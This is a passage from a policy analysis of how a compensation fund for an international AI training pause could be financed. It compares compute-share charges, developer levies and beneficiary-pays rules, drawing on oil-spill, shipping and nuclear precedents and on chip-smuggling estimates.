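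China's share by ownership would roughly double if compute were measured by electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at 11 percent on that measure, using the same Epoch database. The difference is presumably because Chinese-owned chips do less computation per watt.

The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were diverted towards China. About half of these come from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers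 in China by the volume each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

The combined median estimate of AI compute smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Epoch can't narrow the range much because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. It guesses that investigators find about a quarter, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

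Even China's legal stock of AI compute is hard to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because China reveals little about them.

### Renters, landlords and host countries

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI compute, rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each company used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Together, the five used about 30 percent of the world's stock. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran services such as search and advertising.

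These estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its lab, its cloud customers and its own products. A charge based on use would also revive the argument over whether DeepMind is British. If the treaty counted it as British because its headquarters are in London, Britain would owe about 8 billion dollars a year, twice its bill on the UN scale, for chips that belong to an American company.

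Chinese companies also rent chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, produced or rented abroad, and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who worked backwards from the compute that China's AI models require got nearly the same number, but the newsletter describes the number as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch's figures for legal and smuggled chips add up to about 1.9 million, so rented chips probably explain most of the difference.

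Much of this rented capacity is in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, three data centres there hold 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Two of them belong to DayOne, which earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Indonesia would pay for Oracle's chips on Batam if countries were charged by where chips are located, the United States if they were charged by who owns them, and probably China if they were charged by who uses them.

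The Gulf could soon pose the same problem on a larger scale. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same efficiency, 5 gigawatts would support about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Google owned then. If American companies owned those chips and rented them to American developers, a rule based on location would make the Emirates pay for what was largely an American business.

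AI chips can be located in one country and owned by a company from another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies had nine recorded positions in the chain, only one of them in Switzerland. Vietnam hosted four positions, while Vietnamese companies had one. The paper notes that neither link proves that a government is in control. In a pause, the host country can admit or refuse inspectors, while the owner's government can usually put more pressure on the company.

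### The American bill

With shares based on destination, the United States would owe the illustrative fund 72 billion dollars a year and China 10 billion. The nuclear convention's formula would soften this slightly, because it divides one-eleventh of the money by UN rates:

United States: 72 × 10/11 + 22 × 1/11 = 67.5 billion

China: 10 × 10/11 + 20 × 1/11 = 10.9 billion

The convention's cap, the UN rate plus 8 percentage points, would limit the American bill to $30 billion. The table's figures are in billions of dollars and do not account for the cap's gradual rise.

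| Payer | Pure compute share | Nuclear formula, no cap | With the cap | With the cap, others cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.0 | 67.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| China | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 23.5 |
| All others | 18.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 46.5 |
| Total | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The cap would leave the fund 37.5 billion dollars short. If the fund paid out less, as the nuclear fund does, claimants would get about 63 cents on the dollar. If the other members covered the gap, their bills would each more than double, and the rule would no longer charge mainly for compute. A pause treaty that exempted claimants from the cap, as the convention exempts the country where the accident happens, would raise the American bill back to 67.5 billion dollars.

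The case for the uncapped version is that it charges the states whose industries create the hazard. Even a rich country can't train a frontier model without large clusters, and a country with most of the world's chips could train many. Italy, which has done little frontier AI development, would no longer owe 2.8 billion dollars unless it turned out to host an unusually large amount of compute.

The count includes many harmless chips. Meta and Google use some of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The nuclear convention charges for idle reactors, and a treaty's drafters could defend counting these chips on similar grounds, since their owners could switch many of them to training. But a government would find it hard to explain to voters why chips that select advertisements obliged it to pay billions.

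An American negotiator would have a stronger complaint, because the United States has about a quarter of world income but would pay almost three-quarters of the bill under a compute-share rule. China would pay half of what it would owe on the UN scale. American export controls are partly responsible, since they keep chips out of China and so reduce its share of the bill. A compute-share rule can also cancel out the compensation it finances, because the states with the most chips would pay the most and also have the largest claims.

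### Reasons to hide chips or move them

A pause depends on governments finding and declaring every large cluster, but a compute-share rule would give each government a financial reason not to look for them. Based on the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, the illustrative fund would cost about 5,000 dollars a year for each H100-equivalent, around a sixth of the price of a new H100. The nuclear convention's charge on a reactor is too small to create a similar incentive.

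If China declared its smuggled chips, its bill would rise by about $3.3 billion a year at Epoch's median estimate, or by $1.5 billion to $8 billion across Epoch's range. China already has another reason not to declare them, since doing so would mean admitting that its companies obtained them in breach of American law.

Malaysia shows how easily a host country can lose track of AI chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, its Taiwanese supplier, had legally shipped it to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that smugglers declared servers as electric components before trying to re-export them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled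 to China via Malaysia*, found a larger discrepancy in trade records. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exports of only 0.6 billion.

Malaysia's trade minister has asked the United States for a list of Nvidia chip buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A government without this information could not declare its compute accurately, and a charge of 5,000 dollars per H100-equivalent would reduce its incentive to collect it.

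Moving chips would be easier to do openly. Under a charge based on location, the American treasury would save about 5 billion dollars a year for every million H100-equivalents that American companies placed abroad. A member country that received the chips would pay more. Chips placed in a country outside the treaty would drop out of the count, raising every other member's bill. The stock is growing so fast that companies could build their next data centres elsewhere without dismantling existing ones. Inspectors would then have to watch more sites, some of them in countries they could not enter.

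### A fixed baseline date

The simplest way to keep states from hiding or moving chips to lower their payments is to base each state's share on the chips it had on a date before the negotiations began. Negotiators may also want a past baseline for compensation, so the same count could be used for both.

The American bill would depend on the baseline date, because the US share of new compute has risen. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill. A baseline at the end of 2024 would make the bill around 10 billion dollars lower than one in mid-2026.

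The count would also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70 percent of the world's compute a year after the baseline would have been added too late to count. Growth would be slower if the pause also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft allows. If the pause only capped training runs, a country could build a huge AI industry after the baseline without paying any more.

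Chips that were already hidden on the baseline date are harder to deal with. If their discovery raised a state's bill, the state would still have a reason to hide them, but if it did not, the state would benefit from having concealed them. A reasonable compromise would be an amnesty that let states declare hidden chips during the first few months without paying more.

### Charging the owner's country

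Another option is to have the host country report the chips and bill the home country of the company that owns them. The Gulf states and Malaysia would then have no financial reason to undercount foreign-owned chips, and American companies could not lower their country's bill by building abroad. The United States would owe at least 71 billion dollars for the five hyperscalers and about 3 billion more for SpaceXAI.

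Ownership can be hard to establish. Epoch assigns chips to owners informally, and notes that developers or outside investors share ownership of some data centres through joint ventures and special-purpose companies. A treaty would need a legal test, and American export law already has one for deciding which data-centre customers count as Chinese. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese, wherever the customer is registered.

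Exceptions and intermediaries can weaken such a test. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which could cover much of what ByteDance rents, depending on how officials interpret it. Chinese companies may also rent through firms whose ownership raises no concern. And charging the owner helps only when the owner and the host are in different countries. Chinese companies probably keep most of their own chips in China, so the same government would both report them and pay.

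### Penalties and sales records

A penalty can make declaration the cheaper choice if it is large enough. For a state that cares only about the money, hiding a chip stops paying when

penalty > unpaid charge ÷ chance of discovery

If inspectors find a quarter of hidden chips, the penalty has to exceed four times the charge, or 20,000 dollars for each H100-equivalent hidden for a year. If they find a tenth, it has to exceed 50,000 dollars, well above the price of a new H100. For 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the lower figure is about 13 billion dollars. A government that had deceived the inspectors might well refuse to pay that, so the treaty would need sanctions that don't depend on the offender's cooperation, such as withholding compensation or stopping chip sales to it.

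Compensation could also encourage states to declare their chips honestly if the fund paid only for chips declared before the pause. A state with a large claim would then lose money by hiding chips. A country that hosts chips but has no claim would gain little incentive to declare them, and others might declare chips that were broken or did not exist, so inspectors would still have to check the declarations.

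Sales records would give inspectors a second count of chips that governments do not control. Gigabyte traced the rack in Shanghai by its serial numbers. A treaty could require chip makers to register every chip they sell. The first buyer's country would then be billed for each chip until another member accepted responsibility for it. Under this rule, Malaysia would have been billed for the rack, so it would have had good reason to find out who was importing chips and where they went.

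The records would be weakest for chips that China makes and uses at home. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so the gap in the records would be small relative to the world total. But Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. For a large part of China's stock, the fund would therefore depend on what the Chinese government chose to report or what inspectors could find.

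## Levies on oil cargoes, shipping emissions and AI developers

A developer levy would bill companies directly, so no parliament would have to approve the money from its own budget. Companies that receive oil by sea have paid an international charge of this kind since the late 1970s. It finances the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation in London that compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover all the damage. The Funds have paid out £823 million since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

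### Half a penny a tonne

The organisation's main fund, the 1992 Fund, charges anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. That is roughly half the cargo of a very large tanker, so the threshold exempts only small buyers. Under the rules in IOPC Funds (2025), oil counts each time it comes ashore, wherever it was loaded. Oil that comes ashore at two ports counts twice, but transfers between ships at sea are not counted.

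Every year each member state sends the Fund a list of these receivers, with their addresses and tonnages. The Fund's assembly of member states decides how much money it needs, and a division gives the rate:

levy per tonne = total levy ÷ tonnes received in all member states

In November 2025 the assembly asked for £8 million for the General Fund, which covers administration and roughly the first £4 million of each spill. Member states had received 1.445 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, a figure that includes some estimates, so the rate was about half a penny per tonne.

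Larger spills get separate accounts. For the Marine Honour, a tanker that spilled oil in Singapore in June 2024, the assembly first raised £30 million and then another £15 million, at just over a penny per tonne. It charged companies according to the oil they had received in 2023, the year before the spill, so none could reduce its bill by importing less afterwards. A pause treaty could set the baseline for AI companies in the same way.

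In November 2025, the assembly approved four levies totalling £34.5 million. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes of oil in each relevant year would owe about £236,000 for all four, on oil worth several billion dollars. Companies have little reason to fight a charge this small. The illustrative pause fund would need more than 2,000 times the levies' combined total every year.

If the assembly collects too much, companies get the surplus back with interest. After the Erika spill off France in 1999, they paid £118 million and later recovered £51.2 million. A pause fund would need a similar refund rule, because its forecasts of lost profits would be much less reliable than estimates of spill damage.

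The bill is divided very differently from the UN budget. Companies in India pay the most because they received 17.3 percent of the oil, followed by those in Japan with 9.9 percent, South Korea with 9.8 and Italy with 6.9, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026). India pays 1.1 percent of the UN budget. Germany pays 5.7 percent of that budget, but companies there received 2.1 percent of the oil.

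The United States is not a member of the oil funds, and China belongs only on behalf of Hong Kong. The funds can manage without them because a spill in Singapore costs the same whether or not American refineries contribute. A pause fund without American and Chinese companies would lack most of its possible payers.

Some members also belong to a Supplementary Fund, which would provide extra money after a very large spill but has never needed to. It treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil, and the government pays whatever its companies do not cover. Landlocked Hungary and Slovakia have joined on these terms. The last levy, in 2017, was about £1,500 for a million tonnes. With a similar minimum, a levy on AI developers could also collect money from countries that have no AI companies but would still benefit from the pause.

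The Supplementary Fund also began with a cap. When it first collected money, in 2006, Japan received almost 32 percent of the members' oil, but the treaty limited its share of the contributions to 20 percent and the other members paid the difference. The cap ended once the members together received more than a billion tonnes of oil a year. A similar expiry condition would suit a pause fund better than the UN's permanent ceiling, since one payer's early dominance may not last.

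### When a state does not report

The Fund depends on governments to name the companies that receive oil, because it cannot bill companies it doesn't know about. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding. The Dominican Republic had not reported for any year since 1999, nor Syria for any year since 2009. If unreported companies receive a lot of oil, the reported companies pay more than they should.

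In 2016 the members introduced a penalty. If a state is two years behind with its reports, or a company there is two years behind with its payments, the Fund delays compensation to that state's public authorities until the problem is solved. The penalty does not affect claims by private parties such as fishermen and hotel owners. At the end of 2025 it applied to 16 states, including Russia, where two tankers had spilled oil in 2024.

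Since 2023 the director has also been able to estimate a country's missing tonnage from other data and send bills based on the estimate. In 2025 he focused on six countries with long-standing gaps. A pause fund could do the same using chip makers' sales records. The government would then have a reason to correct an estimate that was too high.

Companies have paid 98 percent of what the Fund has billed them. When one falls behind, the IOPC Funds' *Internal Regulations* (2021) require the director to notify its government and ask what it will do. The government is not liable for the debt unless it has volunteered to be. This is adequate for a bill of £236,000, but an AI company that owed 20 billion dollars could afford to litigate for years. A pause treaty would need governments to guarantee the levy, which would bring treasuries back in as payers of last resort.

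The oil industry has also had trouble dividing the cost between its own branches. Shipowners and their insurers pay the first part of the damage, and oil receivers pay most of the rest through the Fund. Two voluntary agreements call for a review of the split every ten years, and for a correction if either side has borne more than 60 percent. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 percent. According to the meeting record in IOPC Funds (2025), the insurers' representative told members that nobody had acted on this because claims from one large spill were still open. Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers would have the same argument over much larger sums, so a treaty should make any correction automatic.

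### The shipping charge that stalled

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, has tried to create a much bigger levy on companies. Its Net-Zero Framework would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions and put the money into a new fund. *Q&A*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief (Gabbatiss, 2025), describes how governments agreed on it. More than 60 countries wanted a flat charge on every tonne of emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, suggested $20 a tonne, the EU $100 and the Pacific islands at least $150. Saudi Arabia, China, Brazil and others opposed any flat levy, so negotiators settled on a charge for excess emissions only.

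The framework sets two targets for the emissions a ship's fuel causes per unit of energy. In 2028 the easier target would be 4 percent below the reference level and the harder one 17 percent below. A ship would pay 380 dollars for each tonne by which it missed the easier target, and 100 dollars for each tonne between the two targets. The lower price would apply until 2030, and governments would set later prices, according to Sidley's *The International Maritime Organization Net Zero Framework* (2025). Owners could avoid the 380-dollar charge by buying credits from cleaner ships.

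Take a ship that emits 50,000 tonnes a year and burns fuel exactly at the reference level:

- Missing the easier target: 4% × 50,000 × $380 = $760,000
- Missing the harder target: 13% × 50,000 × $100 = $650,000

The owner would pay 1.41 million dollars, or about 28 dollars per tonne the ship emitted. The Pacific islands' levy would have cost the owner 7.5 million dollars for the same ship.

Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise 11 to 12 billion dollars a year at first. The fund would reward ships that use very clean fuels, and it would help poor countries and seafarers adapt. The researchers thought the rewards alone might need 12 to 24 billion dollars a year by the early 2030s.

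In April 2025, IMO members approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with the EU, China, India and Brazil in favour. The American delegation had already walked out. Formal adoption was due in October, and a week before the vote three American cabinet secretaries threatened governments that supported the charge with port fees, sanctions and the exclusion of their ships from American ports. Donald Trump called the charge a tax that the United States would not obey. Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). China, India and Panama, which had voted for the framework in April, voted for the delay. Japan and Greece, both major shipowning countries, abstained.

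The year's delay did not produce an agreement. At a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, 55 countries spoke for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. A working group met again in November but produced no text. Some delegations had begun to argue that the pollution treaty that the framework would amend does not allow compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

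The talks in London from 30 November to 4 December ended without a vote on the charge. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that governments postponed adoption until October 2027. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* gives 2029 as the earliest year a charge could start. The United States instead wants a voluntary reward scheme that would also cover liquefied natural gas.

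The original framework could still formally be adopted, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers it increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged. The committee's chair has proposed a weaker version that would begin with a single target, not yet specified, and let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Those investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out. AI companies would probably ask for the same concession, perhaps as a right to spend their levy on their own safety research.

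The shipping industry's largest association had supported a levy and keeps asking for one set of global rules, although a source told AFP that the industry doubts the IMO can manage such large financial flows, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. The main opposition came from the United States and the oil producers, which stopped a charge worth about 12 billion dollars a year, most of which other countries' shipowners would have paid. A levy on AI developers for the illustrative fund would be eight times as large, and American companies would pay most of it.

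### Four things to charge

A levy on AI developers could be charged on their revenue, on spending on data centres, on sales of AI chips or on the compute that companies hold.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to 70 billion dollars in late September 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both figures are unaudited and are scaled up to a full year from a shorter period's sales. Taken at face value, they total about 135 billion dollars.

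Investment is several times larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about 220 billion dollars and Alphabet to 195 to 205 billion, so the total is now higher. The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

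For chips, Nvidia sold 89 billion dollars of data-centre products in the three months to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would be 356 billion. The table shows the levy needed on each base to raise 100 billion dollars a year.

| Base | Size | Charge needed | Charge if the base halved |
|---|---|---|---|
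| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $135 billion a year | 74% | 148% |
| Investment by four large companies | at least $725 billion a year | at most 14% | 28% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $356 billion a year | 28% | 56% |
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | $5,000 each | $10,000 each |

The four bases overlap, because the money that cloud companies invest becomes Nvidia's sales, and developers then rent the chips. Levies on all four would charge much of the same activity several times.

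Revenue is the fairest measure of who is earning money from AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not survive a charge of 74 percent of their revenue. Including Google and Meta would enlarge the base, but these companies build AI into search, advertising and office software, so somebody would have to decide how much of each sale was due to AI. A levy on direct sales of AI alone would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic but miss much of their largest competitors' business. A levy on revenue also ignores costs, so a company could owe billions in a year when it lost money.

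A charge on investment would need the lowest rate, and accountants already record the figures. Even so, Amazon alone would owe about 30 billion dollars, more than the United States would pay on the UN scale. The charge would make companies build less, which is usually a drawback of a tax but would help a pause. It could also offset the incentive to build faster in the hope of more compensation. The four companies could avoid the charge by renting from other builders, so it would have to cover everyone who builds a large data centre.

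Chip sales are the closest equivalent to oil landed at a port, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. A charge at the factory would need only one collector. A charge on Nvidia's sales would miss the chips that Google designs for its own use and would encourage other companies to design their own. But the factory charge would depend on Taiwan collecting money from its own best customers.

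A levy on the compute that companies hold is the only one that would still raise money if they stopped buying chips, and the charge needed per unit falls as the stock grows. If capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2026, its average annual rate since 2022, a charge of about 1,500 dollars per H100-equivalent would be enough by the end of the year. But the levy would give companies a reason to hide chips, as a compute-share rule would for governments. Cloud companies would also have to pay the levy before passing it on to the developers that rent from them.

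### Proposals for taxing AI

None of the best-known proposals for taxing AI was meant to pay for a pause. Most would share the gains from AI if it became extremely profitable. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A company would sign while such profits still looked unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. The paper measures profits against the output of the whole world economy and offers these rates as an illustration:

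| Profit as a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Under the Windfall Clause, with world output at 126.3 trillion dollars, a company would owe nothing on its first 126 billion dollars of yearly profit. It would contribute about 0.7 billion on a profit of 200 billion, and would have to earn around 1.7 trillion in a year to contribute 100 billion. The clause suits a future in which companies earn profits that large, but a pause is meant to delay the systems that might produce them.

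In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a tax that would start sooner, with governments taking perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time somebody pays to use a model. People call this a token tax, after tokens, the word fragments that models process. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales, it would raise about 4 billion dollars a year, enough to fund any inspectorate but only 4 percent of the illustrative fund.

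Unlike Amodei's tax on revenue, a tax on the number of tokens would raise the prices of cheap models by a larger percentage than those of expensive ones. If governments charged one dollar per million tokens, the price of a model that sold them for 50 cents would triple, while the price of an advanced model that sold them for 25 dollars would rise by only 4 percent. The tax would therefore push customers towards the most powerful models, even though those are the treaty's main concern.

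In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed taxing all large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. A company worth $1 trillion could then pay with $25 billion in shares rather than cash. The drawback for a pause fund is that AI companies' shares would probably fall when the pause began, so claimants would receive part of their compensation as shares in companies that the pause had also hurt.

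The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compared taxes on robots, compute and tokens in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025). They argue that as AI replaces human work, governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption, and should tax AI systems themselves only when those systems absorb a growing share of the economy's resources. The usual objection to taxing chips or data centres, that it discourages investment that makes everyone richer, is much weaker under a treaty that already restricts that investment.

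The closest existing equivalent to a compute tax is a US charge on chips sold to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The illustrative fund would need a similar share of Nvidia's sales, 28 percent. But Nvidia accepted the charge to regain access to a market it had lost, whereas it would have to pay a pause levy while its market shrank. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so the administration turned to an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States. A worldwide chip levy would have to comply with the same restriction.

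### Paying companies with their own money

All of these bases except the existing stock of compute could shrink during a pause, when the fund would need the money. Companies would have little reason to build many new data centres if nobody could train a larger model in them. Chip sales would fall further if the treaty also limited production. If investment fell by half, the rate would have to rise from 14 to 28 percent to raise the same amount, and the higher rate would probably reduce investment again. An oil levy does not have this problem, because countries keep importing oil after a spill.

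Using figures from before the pause would stabilise each company's share, as the oil fund's rule for large spills does, but companies might still lack the money to pay. A chip maker might owe billions based on its best year's sales after its customers had stopped ordering. Companies could also go bankrupt, so the treaty would have to specify whether the remaining companies or their governments would cover the shortfall.

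AI developers paying the levy would also be claimants. If Amazon paid 30 billion dollars into the fund, the fund paid the American government for the country's losses, and the government compensated Amazon, much of the money would return to Amazon after lawyers and accountants had taken a share at each step. The oil fund's transfers are useful because the payers and recipients are different, as when a refinery in India pays and a fisherman in the Philippines receives compensation.

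Still, a levy could move money usefully between companies, because a pause would hurt some more than others. The developer with the best model would keep its lead for longer and could stop spending on the next model. A company that owned many chips might earn more from renting them out if factories produced fewer. Nvidia could lose a large part of its sales, and a newer developer might lose its only chance to catch up. A levy on the companies that gained from the pause would be easier to defend than one on the whole industry.

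The companies that did well would mostly be American, though, as would almost all the payers under any of the four bases. The four large investors in the table are all American, so a levy on them alone would raise all 100 billion dollars from American companies. If the United States received 60 billion in compensation, its companies would have paid for all of that and another 40 billion for the rest of the world. The companies' foreign shareholders and customers would bear part of the cost, but members of Congress would see only which companies paid.

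A treaty can oblige the United States to collect money, but Congress would still have to pass a tax, and the department in charge would have to write rules for it. The stalled charge on American nuclear suppliers shows how long the rule-writing alone can take. Other countries would also have to pass laws, and a company could move its sales or data centres to whichever country was slowest to act.

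An AI levy could spread the bill more widely by following the oil fund, which charges the companies that receive oil, so refineries in India and Japan pay the levy on Saudi exports. Governments would charge for AI services in the country where the customer uses them, much as they collect value added tax. Germany would collect from German customers, and the American share would match American use of AI. Each government would raise the money at home, without needing power over a company in California. The United States might still object, as it has to European taxes on digital services, because the sellers would be American companies. But the levy would be harder to call discriminatory, because American customers would pay it at the same rate.

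### Existing models and future profits

A levy on AI services could continue during a pause, since companies would be allowed to keep selling the models they already had. A 10 percent charge on 135 billion dollars of sales would raise 13.5 billion dollars if sales held up, and governments could contribute the other 86.5 billion of a 100 billion dollar fund. If they divided that amount according to the UN scale, the American government's share would fall from 22 billion dollars to about 19 billion.

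Sales might fall, because buyers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so there is no sale to charge the levy on. A levy would make these models more attractive, and they would gradually catch up with the paid ones while the pause kept the most advanced models from improving. Most business customers might accept a rate of 5 or 10 percent for the sake of convenience and support, but a rate of 74 percent would drive them away.

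The alternative is to collect nothing until the pause ends. The fund would borrow to pay claimants, and AI companies would repay the loans once they could train and sell new models. If the fund borrowed $100 billion at the end of each year for five years, at 4 percent interest, it would owe about $542 billion. Companies could repay that over the following ten years at $67 billion a year. They could afford this if AI proved as profitable as its developers expect, and they would pay when they earned the profits that the pause had postponed.

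Lenders would want to know what would happen if the pause lasted 20 years, or if the companies that emerged from it were not the ones that had signed. Governments would probably have to guarantee the loans, so taxpayers would carry the risk. The EU hoped to repay part of its pandemic debt from new taxes, but its members are still disputing them.

A deferred levy would also give the lenders, and any government that had guaranteed the loans, a financial interest in ending the pause early, because each extra year would add more than 100 billion dollars to the debt. That might balance the recipients' interest in keeping their yearly payments, but neither interest would depend on whether it was safe to resume training. The treaty would have to leave the decision to end the pause to people who had no money at stake.

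## Payment by those who gain from the Rhine salt convention to the North Korean reactor freeze

The beneficiaries-pay rule charges states for the safety they gain from a pause, whereas a developer levy collects from the companies that the pause would hurt. In effect, the states that want frontier AI training to stop would pay the states that have to stop it.

Governments have paid each other for restraint before. In 1976 the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland agreed to help France pay to keep mining salt out of the Rhine. In the 1990s South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of two nuclear reactors for North Korea, which had frozen its own nuclear programme in exchange. Both deals disappointed the payers, mostly for reasons other than how they divided the cost.

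### A different principle with almost the same name

Climate philosophers write about a "beneficiary pays principle", under which people who profited from a past harm should pay. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice because they gained from it, even if they did nothing wrong and never asked for the benefit. Edward Page applied the idea to global warming in *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012), arguing that states should give up wealth that came from the activities that cause it. But Simon Caney has pointed out that most people alive today would never have been born without industrialisation, because different couples would have met and had different children. It is therefore hard to say that industrialisation left them better off than they would otherwise have been.

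Applied to AI, the principle would charge those who have already profited from risky development, such as Nvidia's shareholders. Under the beneficiaries-pay rule, countries would pay for what they stand to gain from a pause, regardless of past profits. Bangladesh has earned almost nothing from frontier AI, so it would owe almost nothing under the principle, but it might owe a lot under the rule because a pause would make its roughly 178 million people safer.

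The main moral objection to the rule is that it charges people for the removal of a danger they did nothing to create. If a company in California builds a system that could kill people in Dhaka, making the people in Dhaka pay to remove the danger looks like a protection racket. Payment may also invite new threats, because a government that receives money for giving up one dangerous activity may well demand money for giving up the next. Diamond's *KEDO Resolves Cost-Sharing For North Korean Reactor Project* reports that in June 1998, less than four years after agreeing to the nuclear freeze, North Korea offered to stop exporting missiles if the United States lifted its embargo and paid compensation for the lost sales.

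Defenders of the rule can accept most of this and still reply that a state free to refuse has to be persuaded. A national court can order a factory to stop poisoning its neighbours, but no court can order the United States or China to stop training AI. International law offers little help to states threatened by a neighbour's pollution. In a dispute over the Rhine payments, the tribunal in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004) held that the "polluter pays" principle is not part of general international law. Threatened states therefore often pay. Dieperink (2010), in *International water negotiations under asymmetry, Lessons from the Rhine chlorides dispute settlement*, cites Shlomi Dinar's count of 27 treaties on cross-border pollution, in 22 of which the downstream state made side payments.

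This reply supports paying only what it takes to persuade a state that could really refuse. It doesn't justify collecting the money from the poorest potential victims when richer ones could pay. The comparison with rivers is also limited, because salt flows away from the country that dumps it, while a rogue superintelligence would endanger Americans as much as Bangladeshis. So under the rule, the states that pause would also owe money for their own safety.

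### Salt in the Rhine

The potash mines of Alsace, in eastern France, dug up rock that was 27 percent potassium chloride, which they sold as fertiliser. Another 59 percent was ordinary salt with no commercial value, and from 1931 the mines discharged it into the Rhine through small canals. The Netherlands gets about 65 percent of its fresh water from the river, and the salt made drinking water there taste bad, corroded pipes and threatened greenhouse crops.

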